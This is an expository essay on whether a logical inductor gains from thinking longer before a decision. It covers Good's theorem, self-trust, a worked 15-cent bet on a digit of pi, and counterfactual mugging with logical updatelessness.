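The usual argument for gathering information before a choice rests on a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Good proved it for an agent that observes the result of an experiment, but later versions require only that the agent trust its later beliefs. A logical inductor comes to trust its later prices in a similar way, so a similar result holds for an agent that uses those prices to choose between actions.

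### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent can either choose an act now or do a free experiment first and then choose. Good's theorem states that experimenting first never has lower expected utility than choosing now. It has higher expected utility if there is some chance that the result would make the agent prefer a different act from the one it would choose now.

*The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) gives the example of checking the weather forecast before deciding whether to take an umbrella. Suppose the chance of rain is 30% and the forecast is always right. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 6 whether or not it rains, and leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. The table shows each utility multiplied by the probability of the weather.

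| Act | Dry (70%) | Rain (30%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 4.2 | 1.8 | 6 |
| Leave it at home | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Better act for each kind of weather | 7 | 1.8 | 8.8 |

Someone who decides now has to pick one act for both kinds of weather, so she can expect at most 7. If she checks the forecast first, she can pick the better act for each and expect 8.8. The forecast is therefore worth 1.8 to her.

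The general proof, as Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets it out, compares the same two ways of adding up a table. Let Aⱼ be the acts, Kᵢ the possible states of the world and eₖ the possible results of the experiment. The entry for act j and result k is

g(k, j) = P(eₖ) · Σᵢ P(Kᵢ | eₖ) · U(Aⱼ, Kᵢ)

The expected utility of act j is the sum of its entries over all results. Choosing now therefore has the value on the right below, and choosing after the experiment has the value on the left:

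Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

The inequality holds because the best entry in each column is at least as large as the entry for any particular act. The two sides are equal when a single act has the best entry in every column. For example, if leaving the umbrella at home had a utility of 7 even in the rain, it would be the better act whether or not it rained, and the forecast would have no value.

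Good did not claim much originality for the theorem. Pettigrew traces its first publication to a 1931 paper by the philosopher Janina Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s, in a note published only decades later as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

### From experiments to pure thinking

Good's proof assumes an agent with coherent probabilities who updates on a result e by replacing P(K) with P(K | e). If the agent is also logically omniscient, she already knows the result of any calculation, so the table for it has only one column and the calculation is worth nothing to her. A reasoner who is not logically omniscient can gain from thinking, but she may not be able to list in advance the sentences she might learn.

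*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extended the theorem to uncertain evidence, which changes the probabilities of some claims without making any of them certain. Skyrms extended it to changes of belief that come from thinking alone. His version requires only that the agent regard the change as learning, in the sense that its beliefs satisfy van Fraassen's Reflection principle, no matter how the beliefs change. Skyrms needs the principle for several claims at once, but one claim is enough to show how the argument works.

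Suppose a bet costs 15 cents and pays $1 if q is true. Let utility again equal money. If the agent's probability for q is p, the better of accepting and declining has an expected gain, in dollars, of

V(p) = max(0, p − 0.15)

The graph of V is flat up to 15 cents and then rises in a straight line, so it is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. If the probability is 10% now and will later be either 20% or 0, with equal chances, V is 0 now but will average 2.5 cents later. By Jensen's inequality, a standard result about convex functions, the average of V over the possible later probabilities is at least V at the average later probability. By Reflection, the average later probability is the agent's present probability, so waiting is at least as good as choosing now.

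Reflection is also necessary because V measures how good the later choice will seem at the time, and the agent has to agree now with that assessment. Suppose someone offers a share for 70 cents to the person who plans to toss a coin and move her price from 50 cents to 90 or 10. If she waits, she will buy after heads, even though by her present estimate the share will still be worth only 50 cents. She expects to lose 20 cents half the time, or 10 cents on average, so she does better to decline now.

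In *Learning Experiences, Expected Inaccuracy, and the Value of Knowledge* (2014), Huttegger argues in the opposite direction, deriving Reflection from the idea that a genuine learning experience can't lead a person to make foreseeably worse decisions than she could have made before it. *Learning experiences and the value of knowledge* (2014) proves this for cases with finitely many possibilities. So for such agents, refusing free thinking time on principle would mean distrusting the beliefs that thinking leads to.

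### Letting a later self decide

Exact Reflection is too strong a requirement for a logical inductor, which can be unsure of its own prices. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows why this kind of uncertainty is a problem for exact Reflection. The "expert" in the paper can be another person or one's own later self, and may be uncertain about her own probabilities.

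In one of their examples, exactly one of two claims, a and b, is true, and a person thinks them equally likely. The expert is 90% confident in a if a is true and 80% confident in b if b is true. If the person learns that the expert is 90% confident in a, she can infer that a is true and should be certain of it. This violates Reflection, which requires her to be 90% confident. Yet she should let the expert make decisions for her, because the expert is always more confident in the true claim.

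Dorst and colleagues therefore define trust through decisions. A person values an expert's probabilities if, for every decision, she expects at least as much utility from the act they recommend as from any act she could pick herself. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. For every quantity X and every number t,

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

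where E is the person's own present expectation. Applied to the difference between two acts, this means that if she supposes the expert will rank one act above the other, she does too. She needn't copy the expert's probabilities. *local trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a forecaster who is overconfident when she says 75% but whose choices are still better than those someone would make without her.

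The self-trust theorem for logical inductors resembles Total Trust but covers only sentences. Dorst and colleagues showed that trusting an expert's probabilities for every claim does not guarantee trusting her decisions. Their counterexample, found with the help of a computer search, has three possibilities and a bet that pays 29 in the first, −3 in the second and −13 in the third.

| Whose probabilities | First | Second | Third | Expected gain from the bet |
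|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 17% | 56% | 27% | −0.26 |
| The expert's, if the first is true | 45% | 10% | 45% | 6.9 |
| The expert's, if the second is true | 15% | 70% | 15% | 0.3 |
| The expert's, if the third is true | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.6 |

The person trusts the expert about every claim, yet she expects to lose by a bet that the expert would accept in all three cases. An argument about decisions therefore needs trust in estimates of quantities, such as how much better one act is than another. For logical inductors, the theorem that allows the reasoner to weight her later expectations provides this trust.

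### The counterpart for a logical inductor

The derivation that follows does not come from a published paper but is made here, using theorems that Garrabrant and colleagues prove.

On day n, the agent faces a choice between two acts. Their utilities, Xₙ and Yₙ, are logically uncertain variables between 0 and 1, and a program can efficiently generate the whole sequence of these choices. The agent can choose now or wait until day f(n), where f is a strictly increasing deferral function. For now, there is no penalty for waiting, and waiting doesn't change either act's utility.

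Let xₙ and yₙ be the logical inductor's expectations of Xₙ and Yₙ on day f(n). An agent that waits picks the first act with probability wₙ and otherwise picks the second. The probability wₙ is 0 when xₙ − yₙ is at most 0, rises linearly as the difference grows, and is 1 once the difference reaches δₙ.

If δₙ is one cent, for example, the agent almost always takes the act that looks better on day f(n) and randomises only when the first act is ahead by less than a cent.

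The utility of waiting is then

Zₙ = Yₙ + wₙXₙ − wₙYₙ

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the expectation of a sum comes to match the sum of the expectations. Writing ≈ for a difference that approaches zero as n grows,

Eₙ(Zₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Yₙ) + Eₙ(wₙXₙ) − Eₙ(wₙYₙ)

The weight wₙ depends continuously on prices up to day f(n), so the weighted theorem applies to both acts:

Eₙ(wₙXₙ) ≈ Eₙ(wₙxₙ) and Eₙ(wₙYₙ) ≈ Eₙ(wₙyₙ)

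Replacing each utility with its later expectation gives

Eₙ(Zₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Yₙ) + Eₙ(wₙxₙ) − Eₙ(wₙyₙ)

The weight is above zero only when xₙ is greater than yₙ, so the axioms prove that wₙxₙ is at least wₙyₙ, whatever the later prices are. Just as a logical inductor learns to price theorems near $1, its expectations come to satisfy inequalities that the axioms prove. In the long run, waiting is therefore at least as good as choosing the second act now.

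For the comparison with the first act, the same utility can be written as

Zₙ = Xₙ + (1 − wₙ)Yₙ − (1 − wₙ)Xₙ

The same steps, with the weight 1 − wₙ, give

Eₙ(Zₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Xₙ) + Eₙ((1 − wₙ)yₙ) − Eₙ((1 − wₙ)xₙ)

This time the last two terms can add up to slightly less than zero, because the agent sometimes picks the second act when the first is ahead by less than δₙ. If the first act is ahead by d, the loss is d(1 − d/δₙ), which is never more than δₙ/4. With δₙ at one cent, the soft threshold costs the agent at most a quarter of a cent. If δₙ shrinks to zero as n grows, so does the loss.

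Combining the two comparisons,

Eₙ(Zₙ) ≥ max(Eₙ(Xₙ), Eₙ(Yₙ)) − εₙ, where εₙ → 0

This is the counterpart of Good's theorem. The agent expects to do at least as well by waiting as by taking the better of two acts now, apart from an error that vanishes as n grows. If there is a third act, the agent can treat the delayed choice between the first two as a single act and compare it with the third in the same way.

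The derivation also gives the size of the gain. The product wₙ(xₙ − yₙ) never differs from max(0, xₙ − yₙ) by more than δₙ/4, so if δₙ shrinks to zero,

value of waiting ≈ Eₙ(max(0, xₙ − yₙ)) − max(0, Eₙ(Xₙ) − Eₙ(Yₙ))

Both terms are gains the agent expects compared with taking the second act. The first term is the gain from choosing later, and the second term is the gain from choosing now.

A sharp threshold would fail for paradoxical sentences such as "my price for this sentence on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". An agent that paid 50 cents for a share whenever the price on day f(n) was above 50 cents would buy only when the sentence was false, so it would lose 50 cents each time. With a soft threshold, it would hardly ever buy, because the price on day f(n) comes so close to 50 cents.

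### A 15-cent bet on a digit

Suppose that on day n someone offers a bet that costs 15 cents and pays $1 if the 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7. The logical inductor prices the bet at 10 cents, as it does in the long run if no fast program can predict the digits better than chance. In the derivation, Xₙ is the bet's payout and Yₙ is the 15 cents the agent keeps if it declines.

If it has to choose now, the agent expects to lose 5 cents by accepting, so it declines and gains nothing. If it can wait until the deductive process has settled the digit, it will accept only if the digit is a 7. There is a 10% chance of this, and it would make 85 cents, so the value of waiting is

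0.10 × $0.85 = 8.5 cents

The agent should therefore pay up to 8.5 cents for the delay. A delay for any other calculation would be worth no more, because nothing would help the agent more with this bet than knowing the digit.

| What the agent learns by the later day | Later price | Later choice | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 10 cents | Decline | 0 |
| Whether the digit is a 9 | 0 if it is, about 11 cents if not | Decline | 0 |
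| Whether the digit is odd | 20 cents if it is, 0 if not | Accept if odd | 2.5 cents |
| The digit itself | $1 for a 7, 0 otherwise | Accept if 7 | 8.5 cents |

In the second row, the agent learns something about the digit and changes its price, but the price never rises above 15 cents. The agent would decline anyway, so the calculation is worth nothing. In general, waiting has no value when no later price the agent considers possible would change its choice.

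Ramsey's note concerns acts that a person can adjust continuously, such as the size of a stake. Under his conditions, any information that changes the probability has some value, because even a small change makes a slightly different act the best one. An example is an agent that has to report a probability and is penalized by the square of its error. For this agent, learning whether the digit is a 9 is worth about 0.001 of the maximum penalty.

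Waiting is most valuable when the agent is indifferent between accepting and declining the bet. That would happen if the bet cost 10 cents, and knowing the digit would then be worth 9 cents to the agent. If the bet cost 50 cents, knowing the digit would be worth only 5 cents, because the agent would gain less from a 7. If the bet cost 5 cents, the agent would accept without waiting. Knowing the digit would then be worth 4.5 cents, since it would save the agent 5 cents nine times out of ten.

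Paying for the delay will usually look like a mistake afterwards, but it can still be profitable overall. Suppose each delay costs 5 cents and the agent faces 1,000 of the original 15-cent bets. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, the agent declines about 900 bets, as it would have done without the delay. It makes $85 on the roughly 100 bets it accepts and spends $50 on delays, for a profit of $35. An agent that declined every bet immediately would make nothing, and one that accepted them all immediately would lose $50.

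These totals depend on how often the digits are actually 7s, but the derivation uses only the agent's expectations. If no fast program can find a pattern in the digits, the expected gain matches the actual average gain in the long run.

### What the argument assumes

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the unqualified conclusion of Good's theorem clearly false and looks for the reason in the proof's assumptions. The version for logical inductors makes the same assumptions, and it needs some further ones because its guarantees hold only in the long run.

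The agent must choose by expected utility, both now and later. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which ranks an act partly by what it would indicate about the world. Pettigrew notes that the theorem also needs re-examining under other rules, such as Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which lets a person give extra weight to bad outcomes.

The agent must also expect its later self to use the new beliefs well. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser, who learns correctly from an experiment and then picks the act with the lowest expected utility. The soft threshold rules out this behaviour by fixing in advance how the agent will respond to its later expectations. An agent that doubted it would follow this rule couldn't rely on the result.

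The derivation assumes that thinking longer doesn't change what the acts are worth. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which this kind of assumption fails: Costello has to keep a match dry and finally lights it to make sure, which uses it up. The assumption can also fail if another agent reacts to the delay.

The agent has to know the cost of the delay, or at least the logical inductor has to have a reliable expectation of it. Because expectations are linear, the agent can subtract the expected cost from the value of waiting and wait if the result is positive. In the 15-cent bet, a fee of 8 cents leaves an expected gain of half a cent, and the error εₙ on a particular day could easily be larger than that. The derivation also compares only one delay with no delay, and doesn't help the agent choose among the many computations it could run.

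The most restrictive assumption is that the decision belongs to a long sequence of similar ones. The error εₙ shrinks over such a sequence but may be large for any one choice. If every price were 0 on day 23, an agent relying on those prices would have no reason to pay for a delay, even if the digit would be worth 8.5 cents to it on any sensible estimate. Adding the day-23 bet to a longer list doesn't help, because the guarantee applies only to bets far enough down the list.

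## The case that logical induction leaves the choice to think undecided

The argument for waiting had to supplement logical induction with acts that have utilities, a rule for choosing between them, and a delay that loses a known amount of utility. Garrabrant and colleagues supply none of these. They write that their algorithm "is not a decision-making algorithm", because it does not "think about what to think about". A reader can therefore accept every theorem about a logical inductor's prices and still hold that the theory doesn't settle whether an agent with those prices should think for longer.

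### Two requirements that the algorithm fails

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They built only two of these into LIA, computability and resistance to fast traders, and prove that ten others follow. LIA can't have Gaifman's certainty about general claims, and it is unclear how well it does on two more. It clearly lacks the remaining two, efficiency and decision rationality.

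Efficiency means the algorithm runs fast enough for practical use. Decision rationality means it can focus on the claims that matter for a decision and reason about them as efficiently as the available computing power allows. Garrabrant and colleagues trace this second requirement to Savage's 1967 request for a theory that includes the cost of thinking. An agent should compute only until the right decision is clear. With the 15-cent bet on a 7, for example, it should stop as soon as it finds that the digit is even, because that rules out a 7 and it will decline the bet.

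LIA fails both requirements because it only learns patterns and doesn't account for the resources that learning uses. To make it more efficient, Garrabrant and colleagues suggest restricting it to a narrow subject and a small set of very fast traders. Gradient descent, a standard method for improving numbers in small steps, could then find roughly stable prices. The researchers had not tested whether such a program would learn logical patterns well.

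*Logical Induction* illustrates decision rationality with Goldbach's conjecture. Someone might want a logical inductor to work on this conjecture by using its computing time on sentences that could imply or refute it. However, LIA, the paper's algorithm, has "no obvious mechanism for steering its deliberations". The paper suggests that a separate algorithm could control the computing budget. This algorithm would ask a partly trained logical inductor which mathematical facts bear on the conjecture, and would sometimes decide that training the inductor further was the best use of its time. The paper calls these ideas purely speculative. In such a design, the separate algorithm chooses when to think, and logical induction provides no rule for making that choice.

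### Prices without acts

The reasoner in the market never chooses whether to think longer, because she has to trade at her prices every day and can't decline a bet or ask for more time. An agent with a decision to make can do both, but the logical induction criterion doesn't restrict its choice. Two agents could have the same prices forever while one always took extra time to think and the other never did, and the prices would satisfy the criterion in both cases.

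The theory can cover more than mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a market could price claims about webcam images, which would give an agent beliefs about its surroundings but no acts or goals. They also expect that logical inductors can already replace the logically omniscient reasoners in models from game theory and economics. Those models include acts and utilities, but a logically omniscient reasoner gains nothing from computing, so the models don't need an act of thinking longer, and someone would have to add one.

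There is more than one way to do this. Suppose that on day 50 an agent can take the 15-cent bet on the 10⁵⁰th digit of π, or first pay 5 cents for a delay long enough to find the digit. Its logical inductor priced the claim that the digit is a 7 at 80 cents on day 3, before it had learned how often 7s occur, and prices it at 10 cents on day 50. The table shows what the agent does under three rules.

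| Rule | Expected gains in cents | Verdict on day 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Act on today's prices | Accept: −5. Decline: 0 | Decline at once |
| Wait when the expected gain exceeds the cost | Gain from waiting: 8.5. Cost: 5 | Pay and wait |
| Follow the policy that looked best on day 3 | Accept: 65. Decline: 0. Pay and wait: 63 | Accept at once |

An agent that acts on today's prices doesn't consider thinking as an option. An agent that weighs the benefits and drawbacks of thinking treats it as another possible action. An agent that follows an early policy decided on day 3 how to handle all such bets, and accepting them looked better at that day's prices.

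The early policy looks foolish here because the price on day 3 was so bad. But the forum post *policy selection solves most problems* proposes choosing policies with an early-stage logical inductor, for problems where an agent does better by not acting on everything it later learns. The post calls this method "just a dirty trick" that depends on choosing the early day carefully. The day must be late enough for the prices to be sensible, but early enough that the agent doesn't yet have the information it would do better to ignore. If the inductor had already priced the digit at 10 cents on the early day, the early policy would also have been to pay and wait.

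Paying for the delay is the best of the three verdicts according to the prices on day 50, but accepting at once is best according to the prices on day 3. Self-trust gives some reason to side with the later prices, since a logical inductor comes to defer to them in the long run. But it may not yet defer to them on day 3.

### A schedule that no question can change

LIA prices whatever sentences its traders trade, and neither TradingFirm nor MarketMaker uses any information about what an agent needs to decide. The agent can only choose when to stop, so if it wants the price of Goldbach's conjecture on day 1,000, it has to compute all 1,000 days, including the prices of many unrelated sentences.

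This makes thinking less valuable than it could be. In the earlier version of the 15-cent bet, learning whether the digit was odd was worth 2.5 cents, and learning whether it was a 9 was worth nothing. An agent that could direct its own thinking would do the first calculation and skip the second, but one that relies on LIA can only run it for another day and take whatever that day's computation produces. In their shorter account of the theory, Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the way their inductor updates its beliefs "is not very transparent", so it would also be hard to predict when it would produce the useful result.

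The deductive process can release proved sentences in any computable order, as long as every theorem eventually follows from what it has released. A designer could therefore make it look for proofs related to Goldbach's conjecture first. The process could even use the prices up to day 49 to choose what to try to prove on day 50, because LIA doesn't need the sentences released on day 50 until it computes that day's prices. The procedure would still be computable, so LIA would still produce a logical inductor.

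LIA produces a logical inductor even if the deductive process spends its first billion days proving sums such as "2+2=4". The logical induction criterion permits both good and bad choices about what to prove first, so an agent can't use it to choose between them.

An agent also needs to know how much thinking a question will take. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on risks from AI, notes that the theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for various tasks. An agent may know that finding a digit is worth 8.5 cents but not know whether 5 cents' worth of computing will find it.

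### One decision on one day

Even an agent with a decision rule and a known delay has to rely on guarantees that hold only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that there is "ample room to disagree" about how well LIA achieves a property that holds only in the limit, or with errors that vanish slowly. An agent with a single decision to make has no guarantee that thinking longer will improve that decision, even slowly.

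The argument comes from closure under finite perturbations, the theorem that changing a market's prices on a finite number of days never affects whether it is a logical inductor. The example in which every price is 0 on day 23 relies on this theorem.

The proof has to deal with traders that react to old prices. Suppose a market prices some theorem at 50 cents every day, and a trader's daily purchase, in shares, equals the theorem's day 1 price in dollars. The trader buys half a share a day and exploits the market. If the day 1 price were 0 instead, the same trader would never buy anything and would make no money.

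Garrabrant and colleagues therefore construct a new trader that works from "false reports". Its program contains the original prices for the changed days and uses them instead of the new ones, so it keeps buying half a share a day. It places the same orders as the old trader and pays the same prices on the unchanged days. The two traders' net worths can differ only by a fixed amount, the difference in what they pay on the changed days. If the old trader's losses were limited and its possible gains unlimited, the same is true of the new one. The altered market therefore fails the test if the original does, and the same argument works in the other direction.

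Someone can therefore replace a logical inductor's prices on day 50 with any other list of prices and still have a logical inductor. The table shows three logical inductors that differ only on day 50. In each case, the agent waits if the expected gain exceeds the 5-cent cost, and its other prices that day are consistent with its price for the digit.

| Price of "the digit is a 7" on day 50 | Better choice without waiting | Gain from waiting | Verdict |
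|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | Decline | 0.85 cents | Decline at once |
| 10 cents | Decline | 8.5 cents | Pay and wait |
| 98 cents | Accept | 0.3 cents | Accept at once |

All the theorems about logical inductors, including self-trust, hold for all three. So even after an agent has settled on a decision rule, getting its prices from a logical inductor gives it no reason to wait, accept or decline on day 50. The derived result that waiting is at least as good as choosing now also holds for all three, because its error term can be as large as necessary on any one day.

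### What LIA guarantees on every day

An agent runs a particular logical inductor, though, and nobody proposes to overwrite its prices on the day of an important decision. If the agent runs LIA, the traders' orders determine the price on day 50.

LIA also guarantees that on every day, each trader's total gains so far are within a fixed limit, which is $12 for trader 1 with a $1 budget. Suppose trader 1 looks for theorems priced below 99 cents, buys one share at a time, and waits for the proof before buying again. It never has more than $1 at risk, so a $1 budget is enough. It makes at least a cent on each purchase, so the $12 limit means it can make fewer than 1,200 purchases, however long the market runs.

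But a useful trader is unlikely to be first on the list. If LIA lists programs from shortest to longest, a 20-bit program comes at about position one million, and the limit on its gains, in dollars, has about 300,000 digits. The limit is this large partly because LIA halves the weight at each position on the list. The proof would also work if the weight halved with each extra bit of program length, given a suitable encoding of programs. The limit for the 20-bit program would then be about $6.3 million, so the trader could still make about 630 million purchases that each gain one cent. Most interesting programs are longer than 20 bits, and each extra bit doubles the limit.

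The guarantee also limits only the total mistakes, not when they happen, so the price on day 50 could be one of them. Finite-time bounds do exist for a particular algorithm, but they are far too weak to help with a single bet.

### The comparison with Solomonoff induction

Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use, and compare them to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. Solomonoff's ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis about a sequence of observations and gives more weight to simpler ones. No program can compute its predictions, but its basic method of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is now common in machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical induction will be useful in the same way.

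Solomonoff's theory has no decision rule either. Marcus Hutter later added one in AIXI, a theory in which an agent uses a predictor like Solomonoff's to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. On this view, logical induction is not flawed for describing only beliefs, because someone else can add a decision rule.

Solomonoff's predictor has the same problem with single decisions. It does at least as well as any computable predictor, apart from a constant amount of error, but much of that error could fall on the one day that matters to an agent. Any method that starts with almost no assumptions and learns everything from experience is likely to have this weakness, though knowing this doesn't help an agent with only one decision to make.

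The comparison with AIXI helps least with deciding when to think. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it never has to decide how long to compute and only needs a rule that maximises expected reward. An agent with limited computing power also needs a rule for how long to compute. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) describes the existing resource-limited versions of AIXI and of Solomonoff's predictor as "somewhat ad-hoc", and names as the larger goal a complete decision theory that accounts for the computation an agent uses. It adds that even after the best decision rule is defined, finding an algorithm that follows it might take further research.

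### Many decisions of one kind

A more practical reply is that most decisions belong to a series of similar ones, and a fixed number of bad days matters less as the series gets longer. The agent that pays for delays makes about $35 on 1,000 of the 15-cent bets. If all its prices were 0 on 20 of those days, it would decline those 20 bets without paying for a delay and miss an average of 3.5 cents on each, or 70 cents in total.

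*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) starts with agents that face one decision problem after another, such as bets on remote digits of π or games against other agents. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions of high rewards prove correct.

If the agent can pay for a delay, one hypothesis might recommend paying and promise an average gain of 3.5 cents per bet. The agent would then learn from its own results whether the delays were worth the money, without having to rely on its expectations about its later prices. This setup includes the acts and rewards that logical induction lacks. But requiring the agent to test a hypothesis infinitely often doesn't determine when the first test must happen, so it doesn't help an agent that will face the choice only once.

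The reply also works only if the bets have similar stakes. If one of the 1,000 bets is 10,000 times larger than the others and falls on a bad day, the agent misses an expected gain of $350 on that bet, about ten times what it makes on all the others combined.

An agent that faces a decision only once can sometimes get the repetition it needs just by computing. Before betting on the 10⁵⁰th digit, it can practise on thousands of earlier digits that it can compute, and check how often delaying the bet would have been worthwhile. A logical inductor learns to price a bet on a 7 at 10 cents in much the same way.

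This works well for π because it is easy to see which practice bets resemble the real one. Seeing this is much harder for a mathematician deciding whether to spend another year checking a proof before others rely on it. She could look at how often a further year of checking has found errors in other proofs, but she would first have to decide which of those proofs are similar enough to hers to count.

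## The case that thinking longer can make an agent worse off

The argument for waiting relied on the assumption that an act's utility doesn't depend on whether or when the agent learns something. This assumption can fail when another agent responds to what the first agent would do once it knew the answer. Thinking longer can then make the first agent worse off, even if the thinking uses no resources and the agent has excellent beliefs.

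### A digit of π in place of a coin

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment about a reliable predictor whose offer depends on a coin toss. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009) replaced the coin with a digit of π.

Suppose the predictor announces an offer today that depends on the 87,653rd digit, which the agent has not computed. If the digit is odd, the predictor will ask the agent for $100 tomorrow. If the digit is even, the predictor will pay the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 had the digit been odd. (Nesov's version swaps odd and even.) The agent assigns a probability of 50% to the digit being even.

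| What the agent does today | Digit odd | Digit even | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to paying if asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| Computes the digit and keeps its options open | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that computes the digit first and finds it is odd has no reason to pay, because the $10,000 was available only if the digit was even. It refuses and saves $100. But the predictor knows this agent would refuse, so it pays nothing if the digit is even. Computing first therefore costs the agent $4,950 in expectation, even if the computation is free.

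Good's theorem fails here because its proof picks the best act in each column of a table separately. That works only if the agent's choice in one column doesn't change the payoffs in the others. In the mugging, refusing in the "odd" column removes $10,000 from the "even" column.

A logical inductor can defer to its later price for "the digit is odd" and still want to stop its later self from acting on that price in the usual way, so the agent's beliefs are not at fault. The computation isn't harmful in itself either, since an agent that has already committed to paying loses nothing by computing the digit afterwards.

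### What the predictor has to work out

If the digit is even, the predictor has to decide what the agent would have done if it were odd, even though it is mathematically impossible for that digit to be odd. Nesov's predictor does this by editing the agent's program. It finds the step that computes whether the digit is odd, replaces the result with its opposite, and runs the rest.

Wei Dai, who proposed the decision theory discussed below, objected that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if 1 were even. The answer depends on how the predictor edits the program. A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* raises a similar difficulty with an agent that checks the digit itself, because a correct check could never have come out odd.

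Nesov also suggests treating the position of the digit as random. The predictor can then test the agent on a position where the digit is odd. If half of 1,000 such digits are odd, an agent that always pays loses $50,000 on those and makes $5 million on the rest, while one that always refuses makes nothing. A binding commitment avoids the difficulty because the predictor only has to read the commitment.

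### A predictor weaker than the agent

In a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent that makes the choice gets the benefit. The agent that pays $100 in the mugging never benefits, which may make the mugging seem a poor reason to avoid thinking.

In Newcomb's problem, an open box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to leave the open box, and nothing otherwise. In this version, the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out what the predictor did. Once it knows, it gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking only the closed one, whatever the closed box contains. A predictor that has learned how such agents behave leaves the closed box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. An agent that settled on taking only the closed box before doing the calculation gets $1 million.

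In *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Abram Demski calls cases like this "all-upside" and the mugging "mixed-upside". In an all-upside case, an early decision makes the agent richer in its actual situation. In a mixed-upside case, the gain goes to a possible version of the agent, which the agent may later learn never existed, so the value of the decision depends on the agent's initial probabilities.

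### Choosing early and keeping to the choice

An updateless agent chooses a policy using its early beliefs and follows that policy whatever it learns later. The policy can still depend on later information, as in "take an umbrella if the forecast is rain". Wei Dai's updateless decision theory applies this idea to observations, and an agent that follows it pays in the original counterfactual mugging, which uses a coin flip. Logical updatelessness extends the idea to facts that the agent learns by computing.

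*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for the extension. Suppose an AI has to write a successor program that will face the mugging. The AI can't compute the digit, but its successor will be able to. The AI decides only whether the successor should pay, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd. Any AI that assigns a probability near 50% to the digit being even will write a successor that pays. If the AI wouldn't pay in the same position, it has a reason to replace itself with a different program.

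But the successor may find the digit as obvious as 2+2=4. It would then be giving away $100 for the sake of a world it knows is impossible.

Scott Garrabrant, first author of *Logical Induction*, explained in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) why this kind of updatelessness is harder than the kind concerning observations. In simple models of updatelessness, the agent is logically omniscient from the start and only makes observations later. It can list an action for every possible observation, and its later selves can follow the list without thinking. An agent that learns by computing becomes more capable over time. Its early self can't prepare a response to every mathematical discovery, so it has to hand control to a more powerful program that it doesn't understand. Garrabrant compares this to a person trying to direct an AI more capable than herself.

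It is also unclear which early beliefs the agent should use. A Bayesian can return to her prior, the probabilities she had before seeing any evidence, but a logical inductor has no obvious equivalent. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* tried to use a universal inductor as the prior, which is roughly a logical inductor with no deductive process to learn from. The attempt failed because a short program generates the digits of π, while a string that matches π for a long way and then departs from it takes longer to describe. A powerful universal inductor gives that string a much lower probability, so it already has good beliefs about the later digits of π and can't treat them as a coin toss.

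Demski's method in *policy selection solves most problems* instead uses the early prices of an ordinary logical inductor. An agent using this method pays in the mugging if the inductor can't compute the digit by the chosen day.

### How early is early enough?

The agent doesn't need an accurate price for the mugging. If p is its price in dollars for "the digit is even", committing to pay is worth

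10,000p − 100(1 − p) = 10,100p − 100

dollars, which is positive whenever p is above about 1 cent. This makes the commitment robust for digits of π, but risky for sentences that the early market prices badly. If the early price of "2+2=5" is 2 cents, the agent will commit to paying $100 for a chance of $10,000 if 2+2=5. Nothing in the logical induction criterion rules out such a price on an early day.

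No day is clearly the right one, either. Demski asks how many tests an agent should run if the mugging depends on whether a large number is prime. Suppose the predictor chooses a hundred-digit number, asks for $100 if it is not prime, and otherwise pays $10,000 on the same condition as before. Simple arithmetic gives the chances below for such a number.

| What the agent knows | Chance that the number is prime | Value of committing to pay |
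|---|---|---|
| Only its length | 1 in 230 | −$56 |
| It is odd | 1 in 115 | −$12 |
| It is odd and not a multiple of 3 | 1 in 77 | +$31 |

An agent will refuse to pay if it commits before the second test, but will agree to pay if it commits after the number has passed both tests.

Running both tests and committing only if the number passes is worth about $10 at the outset, because about a third of numbers pass. This assumes that the predictor imagines a non-prime number that passes the same tests. A third test improves the plan for the same reason, and so does a fourth. But if the agent continues until it knows whether the number is prime, it will refuse whenever the answer is no, and the predictor will never pay it.

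The agent may not know how close it is to that point. A comment on *Two Types of Updatelessness* argues that an agent too weak to prove the answer is also too weak to prove that the answer is hard to find. Demski replies that a logical inductor could guess this from experience with similar problems. That seems right for distant digits of π, but less so for an unfamiliar question.

Keeping to early beliefs forever causes another problem. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a case where the predictor returns a week later with the same offer and the same coin. Suppose the coin is a digit that has already turned out to be odd. The agent's early price for "even" is still 50 cents, so paying again looks worth $4,950. If the predictor comes back every week, the agent pays $5,200 a year and never receives anything.

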